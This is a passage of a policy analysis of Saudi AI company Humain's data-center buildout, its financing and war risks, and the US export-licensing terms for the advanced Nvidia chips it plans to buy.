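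The AWS region is closest to completion. In *AWS to launch an infrastructure region in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Amazon promised three availability zones, separate locations with their own power and cooling so a failure at one does not stop the others. At LEAP, Amazon was still aiming to open the region in December 2026. It does not appear to have announced the opening as of 5 December.

### How much power 600,000 chips would need

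The October expansion makes it possible to estimate how much capacity the larger Nvidia plan requires:

84 MW ÷ 27,000 GPUs ≈ 3.1 kW per GPU

600,000 GPUs × 3.1 kW ≈ 1.9 GW

The 3.1 kW covers each GPU and its share of the servers, memory and network around it. All the data centers in Saudi Arabia, including those that do no AI work, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official Saudi data that Hancock cites. The 600,000 GPUs would need about four times that.

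The estimate is rough because power per chip varies by generation, and also by how a company counts it. Nvidia is working on a Japanese data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 140 MW of capacity, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. Applying the different ratios to the 600,000 GPUs gives:

| Project | Power per GPU | Capacity for 600,000 GPUs |
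|---|---|---|
| Humain, Blackwell Ultra | 2.3 kW | 1.4 GW |
| Humain, Vera Rubin | 3.3 kW | 2.0 GW |
| Japan, Vera Rubin | 5.1 kW | 3.1 GW |

The Japanese figure may include cooling and other overhead that Humain leaves out. Even the lowest estimate is three times the kingdom's total capacity in early 2026.

The middle estimate of 1.9 GW happens to equal Humain's earlier target for 2030. But the 600,000 GPUs are part of a three-year plan from November 2025, so installing them all in Saudi Arabia would mean reaching that target about two years early. A large share would have to go to the United States, or the plan would have to take longer.

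### Can Humain keep to its timetable?

Humain told Bloomberg in September 2026 that its timetable was still on track despite the war with Iran. But the projects it has announced in detail fall far short of the target. Oxagon's first 100 MW, the 100 MW Riyadh tender, the 84 MW of Nvidia equipment and the 50 MW AI Zone total 334 MW, which is 18% of 1.9 GW and 11% of 3 GW. The total may be lower, since some of the Nvidia equipment could go into buildings already counted.

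The Oxagon project has also fallen behind an earlier schedule. When DataVolt and the site's developer signed their first agreement in February 2025, they expected a 1.5 GW first phase to be operational by 2028. They now plan to have 100 MW of a 360 MW phase available that year, and the campus would eventually reach 1.5 GW. The delay may have started before Humain joined the project, but it makes the company's assurance hard to accept without more evidence.

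Saudi data-center capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, or by roughly 90 MW a year. Humain alone would have to add about 400 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, and more than 600 MW a year to reach the 3 GW target. Large data centers can add capacity in large steps, so a slow start does not rule out such growth, but Humain would need several sites much larger than the ones it has started.

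#### Money

On 8 November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, signed two loan agreements with Humain worth up to $667 million. One provides up to $293 million for GPUs that use about 25 MW. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The loans are the first under a non-binding framework from January, which covered up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

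The GPU loan comes to about $12 million per MW and the Riyadh construction contract to about $10 million. At those combined rates, 1.9 GW would cost roughly $41 billion and 3 GW roughly $65 billion. The cost could well be higher, because the loan may not cover the full price of the GPUs.

Aramco's cash, the Infra loans and a $2.5 billion data-center fund that Humain hopes to raise from Saudi and foreign investors would total $5.8 billion. PIF has also put in money, and partners such as AWS may pay for part of the equipment. But Humain still has to find most of the money, while PIF is cutting back and wants its companies to rely on it less.

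Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares to the public. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and by September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare the listing. Humain has not set a firm date or size. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing would provide permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper. But he said a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, "with most of its capex still ahead of it". Investors would have to value the company before its main assets were built.

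#### Customers and power

Lenders and shareholders will want to know who will rent the computing power. The unnamed US customer would take 60% of the October expansion, but that contract was not final. Aramco plans to use Humain's data centers in its own operations. Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company, partnered with Humain in August 2026 to expand AI infrastructure and cloud services in the kingdom, according to Business Wire's *Together AI e HUMAIN formano una partnership strategica* (2026). These are real sources of demand, but no public evidence shows that they add up to gigawatts.

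Nexithon Technologies interprets the Infra loans as a bet that grid connections, more than chips, will limit the growth of data centers. The kingdom has plenty of energy, but a data center can't use it until someone builds the substations and power lines. Paying for the grid first makes sense if that construction takes longer than getting the GPUs. The 1 GW of connections would still serve only a third of the 3 GW target, and Humain would need export licenses for far more GPUs than the 35,000 in the license announced in 2025.

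#### The war

Iranian drones hit three AWS data centers during the war, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and other services, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to CSIS. In September 2026, AWS announced that it could not reactivate certain sites in the two countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

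Saudi data centers seem to face a somewhat lower risk of Iranian attack. Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, but none in Saudi Arabia. In the CSIS analysis, Joseph Farsakh says he thinks Iran attacked Saudi Arabia less fiercely than the UAE because Riyadh had kept more distance from Israel. That protection is uncertain, since Iran did hit a Saudi refinery, and could weaken if Saudi Arabia normalizes relations with Israel, as Trump wants.

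Farsakh expects the war to make data centers harder to finance, because insurers will charge more and company boards will hesitate to make ten-year commitments to a region threatened by missiles and drones. He also notes that the undersea cables serving Gulf data centers pass through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, which are both vulnerable. Oxagon is on the Red Sea, so it avoids the risk in Hormuz but not the one in the Red Sea.

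Investors have not abandoned the Gulf, though. The investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-center partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead, and Amazon kept the December date for its new Saudi cloud region after losing sites elsewhere in the Gulf. The damage in Bahrain and the UAE could increase demand for the Saudi region, at least from customers who have to stay in the Gulf. The war will probably raise Humain's costs more than it reduces interest in its projects, and the company was already far short of the money and construction it needs for 2030.

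## On what terms may Saudi Arabia buy advanced American chips?

Saudi Arabia can buy the most advanced American AI chips only under an export license, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item to a particular foreign buyer. In November 2025, the department announced that it had approved Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It attached security conditions but did not give their details. The UAE has had easier terms since July 2026, which Saudi Arabia does not yet have.

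### How the licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal basis for restricting "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and decides on applications. For AI chips, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The seller classifies the product. The control list covers powerful AI chips under the number 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090.
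2. The seller checks the destination. BIS requires a license for countries in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also belong to the favored groups A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology.
3. The seller checks who will own and use the chips. A company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo needs a license wherever it operates, and so does any subsidiary of such a company.
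4. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, applies to BIS. Humain is the buyer, but it has to supply much of the information and many of the assurances.
5. BIS approves or refuses the sale. It can attach conditions and monitor whether the buyer keeps to them.

BIS does not appear to have published a checklist for Saudi applications, but its UAE rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, gives some idea of what it looks for. When a company there asks for approval, BIS weighs US security and foreign policy interests, the company's ability to comply with the rules, and its compliance record.

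The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. On 13 May 2025, the day of the signing in Riyadh, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Saudi Arabia still needed a license, as it had before the rule existed. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) explains that the bureau dropped only the requirements that the rule had added.

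The Trump administration first promised to replace the Biden rule. In July 2026, however, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to do so, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026 and restored the older license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia has therefore needed individual approvals throughout the partnership.

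### Why Humain waited six months

Nvidia and Humain announced their first 18,000 chips in May 2025, but Humain did not get US approval until 19 November. In August its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that a Saudi regulator had cleared the purchase and that the rest depended on governance, protocols and the US government's approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported that at the end of October he said Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company on a US blacklist.

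Commerce does not appear to have explained the delay. Most likely, the companies announced their deals before the two governments had agreed on how to protect the chips, just as BIS was abandoning the rule that would have set common terms. G42, the UAE's main AI company, was approved on the same day as Humain for the same number of chips, which suggests that the delay was due more to American policy toward the Gulf than to a problem at Humain.

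### The Strategic AI Partnership and the 35,000 chips

The two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on the day of the approval. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, presided over the signing. The joint statement covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and "high-value investments", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). The two governments plan to use Saudi Arabia's land, energy and location to build data center clusters that serve customers in the kingdom and abroad.

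The House Republican Policy Committee describes the AI agreement as a memorandum of understanding that gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems with safeguards, but does not specify the safeguards. The published descriptions of the agreement give no number of chips, and it is unclear whether either government has published the full text. A memorandum would not normally oblige BIS to grant any license, so the Commerce approval matters more to Humain.

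The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests they were still working out some details. Amin nevertheless announced that Humain had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

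| Subject | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent | how BIS converts other chips into GB300s |
| Security | Humain must meet "rigorous" requirements | the rules for buildings, staff and networks |
| Reporting | Humain must report, and BIS monitors compliance | what Humain reports and how often |
| Chinese equipment | Amin promised not to buy from Huawei | whether the license requires this or covers other Chinese suppliers |
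| Ownership | PIF holds 51% and Aramco 49% | whether the license limits changes of owner |
| Customers | a general US rule restricts large-scale service to Chinese companies | whether Humain's license goes further |

In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington research institute, senior fellow Mohammed Soliman urged Commerce to publish the requirements. He argued that chipmakers and data-center operators need to know the rules before they make large investments. He also called for a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because AI chips are soon outperformed by newer models. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the conditions are strict, which they cannot do now.

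#### How far 35,000 chips go

Humain plans to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years:

35,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 5.8%

The 35,000 approved chips are about 6% of the 600,000 in the Saudi plan, but some of the 600,000 would go to American sites and need no export license. If half stayed in the United States, the approval would cover about 12% of the chips bound for Saudi Arabia. Soliman estimates that 1 GW of capacity takes about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would need about 70 MW. He calls the number modest but thinks the approval matters because it sets up a legal route for much larger sales.

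Humain could reach the limit fairly soon. Its October 2026 expansion includes about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the GB300's generation, and 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips. If BIS counts each Vera Rubin chip as *r* GB300s, the expansion fits within the approval only when:

6,000 + 21,000*r* ≤ 35,000, or *r* ≤ 1.4

A new generation usually improves on the last by more than that. The first 18,000 GB300s would also use about half the allowance, unless those 18,000 include the 6,000. Humain will therefore probably need a new license to finish the October expansion, and will certainly need one to come near 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia.

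No later approval for Humain appears to be public, but by the end of August 2026, systems with AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These chips almost certainly needed a license. They may count toward the 35,000 already approved, since that approval covers equivalent chips, or AMD may have a separate license.

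### What the UAE has that Saudi Arabia lacks

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of group D:4 and into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favorable treatment under US export rules. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, had this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). For AI chips, however, the new status helps only buyers that BIS has approved.

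| Buyer | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | no license needed | license needed |
| Main AI company | no license needed for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | license needed for Humain |
| Large American technology companies | no license needed for eight, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI | license needed |
| Other companies | license needed | license needed |

The row on American companies matters for the AI Zone that AWS and Humain plan in Riyadh. Amazon could bring its chips into the UAE without applying for permission, but in Saudi Arabia it has to apply for every controlled chip that an existing license does not cover.

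BIS gave several reasons for favoring the UAE, including its help in the war with Iran, its own export controls and its investment in the United States. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same benefit, although it is a major non-NATO ally. Such defense titles do not themselves authorize exports, a point Morgan Lewis makes about the UAE's separate title of Major Defense Partner.

Hancock reported that Saudi Arabia still lacked A:5 status in September 2026. The main changes BIS listed in its November rule did not include an upgrade for the kingdom. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf countries.

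#### Would outside investors help Humain?

G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless the company has obtained a new approval or "become" a US company by then. The rule does not define what becoming a US company means. G42 has held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. Soliman, who also works on AI at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that G42 can keep its access to chips by bringing in outside capital, possibly with American majority ownership. He thinks Humain is seeking investors both to pay for construction and to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington".

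His account fits the American rule better than it fits what Humain has done since. Aramco's purchase of a 49% stake in November 2026 left Humain wholly in state hands. The UAE's exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, so if the same terms applied to Saudi Arabia, Humain would need its own approval. Listing a minority of its shares by 2029 would raise money but would not make it an American company. If Washington demands majority American ownership, Saudi Arabia will have to decide whether easier access to chips is worth losing control of its national AI company.

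Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the UAE rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its security risks. BIS had promised to "favorably review" sales to MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). An upgrade for Saudi Arabia would probably raise similar questions because PIF does business with Jared Kushner's investment firm.

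### Could China gain from the sales?

Much of the security debate concerns diversion, in which a controlled chip, or remote access to it, reaches a user the license does not allow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) names China as the destination. His testimony is evidence of a general risk, but it does not show that chips have leaked from Saudi Arabia.

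Supporters can reply that sales to Humain are easier to police than sales through a chain of resellers, because BIS knows where Humain's chips are supposed to be and can demand reports on them. In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia's absence from that list is weak evidence in its favor, because the list was meant to impose a license requirement that the kingdom already faced. The five countries now have better terms in one respect, since American companies can bring chips into them without a license if the exporter reports the sale. Saudi Arabia appears to have no such exemption.

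#### Remote access

A Chinese company can rent access to a chip over the internet instead of smuggling one. This risk is especially relevant to Humain, which wants to sell computing power to customers abroad. BIS addressed it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

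The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that also accounts for the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published figures, that equals roughly 750 of its older H100 chips, or far fewer GB300s. BIS adds together data centers that operate as one network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

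This answers much of the objection on paper, but Chinese companies can still rent computing power below the threshold, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Enforcement also depends on data centers finding out who ultimately owns their customers. BIS has threatened import restrictions or a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives the Saudi government a reason to watch Humain's customers itself.

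#### Saudi ties to Chinese companies

Critics can also point to the kingdom's own links with China. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centers in Riyadh in 2023, and Aramco's venture capital arm invested in the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. That investment matters more now that Aramco owns almost half of Humain. Such links create more ways for American technology to leak, though they do not prove that anyone would pass it on.

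Amin's promise on Huawei partly addresses this concern, but it covers only what Humain buys, not what its owners or other Saudi companies do. A stronger safeguard would keep Chinese equipment and staff away from any site with licensed chips. Humain's license may already require that, but outsiders cannot check.

### Computing power abroad and in the hands of the Saudi state

Another objection is that the United States gives up some control over AI when companies build data centers in the Gulf. While advanced chips are scarce, each one in Riyadh is one fewer for an American site. In Humain's October expansion, for example, an unnamed US customer would take 50 of the 84 MW. A future Saudi government could try to use its control over that capacity as leverage in a dispute with Washington. Gulf data centers also face physical danger, as the Iranian strikes on AWS sites in Bahrain and the UAE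 showed.

Soliman argues the opposite, that the United States has to add capacity overseas to outbuild China, and that Gulf data centers would let American companies serve Asia and Africa from sites that Washington has approved. His case is good if the Gulf adds power and money that American projects could not get at home. It is weaker if chip supply is the limit, because Saudi sites would then mostly move computing power rather than add to it. At 35,000 chips the loss to the United States is small either way, but at several hundred thousand it would matter much more whether chip supply is the limit.

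Another objection to the sales concerns human rights. Saudi Arabia is an authoritarian monarchy, and the state controls Humain. Chips that run a business chatbot can also help a government search private messages or identify critics from video. The published American conditions do little to address this. The remote-access rule restricts Chinese companies but does not limit what Saudi agencies may do with computing power inside the kingdom.

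Saudi security agencies can probably carry out routine surveillance with less advanced chips, or with Chinese ones, so refusing the sales would probably protect few people from it. That is still no reason to sell without limits on use, because Washington has the most influence over Humain before it grants the licenses.

### Would a refusal push Saudi Arabia toward China?

The main strategic argument for selling the chips, which Ratney sets out for CSIS, is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from Chinese suppliers, and its orders would help Chinese companies improve. Soliman similarly wants Washington to set clear standards so that emerging markets choose American technology.

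Some evidence suggests that the kingdom would not switch easily to Chinese chips. Humain waited six months for American chips and gave up Huawei equipment to get them, which suggests that it did not consider the Chinese alternative equal. In 2025 Huawei was quickly improving its Ascend AI chips, but its influence abroad was still limited, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom*. A long American refusal to sell could still have changed Humain's choice, particularly as the Chinese chips improved.

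Later events support Ratney's objection that Washington undercut this case by also offering advanced chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about 25 times Humain's approval, although the chips may not be equally powerful. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not prove that China received any. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all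 four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed companies.

The approvals for China weaken arguments on both sides of the Saudi debate. Supporters can less easily present sales to Riyadh as part of a plan to stay ahead of China when Chinese companies can buy American chips directly. Diversion through Saudi Arabia also matters less for any chip that a Chinese company can get under license. The commercial argument for sales still holds, because Humain's orders would go to American companies instead of Huawei. The security argument for strict Saudi terms now depends mainly on the newest chips, such as the GB300, if Washington continues to withhold them from China.
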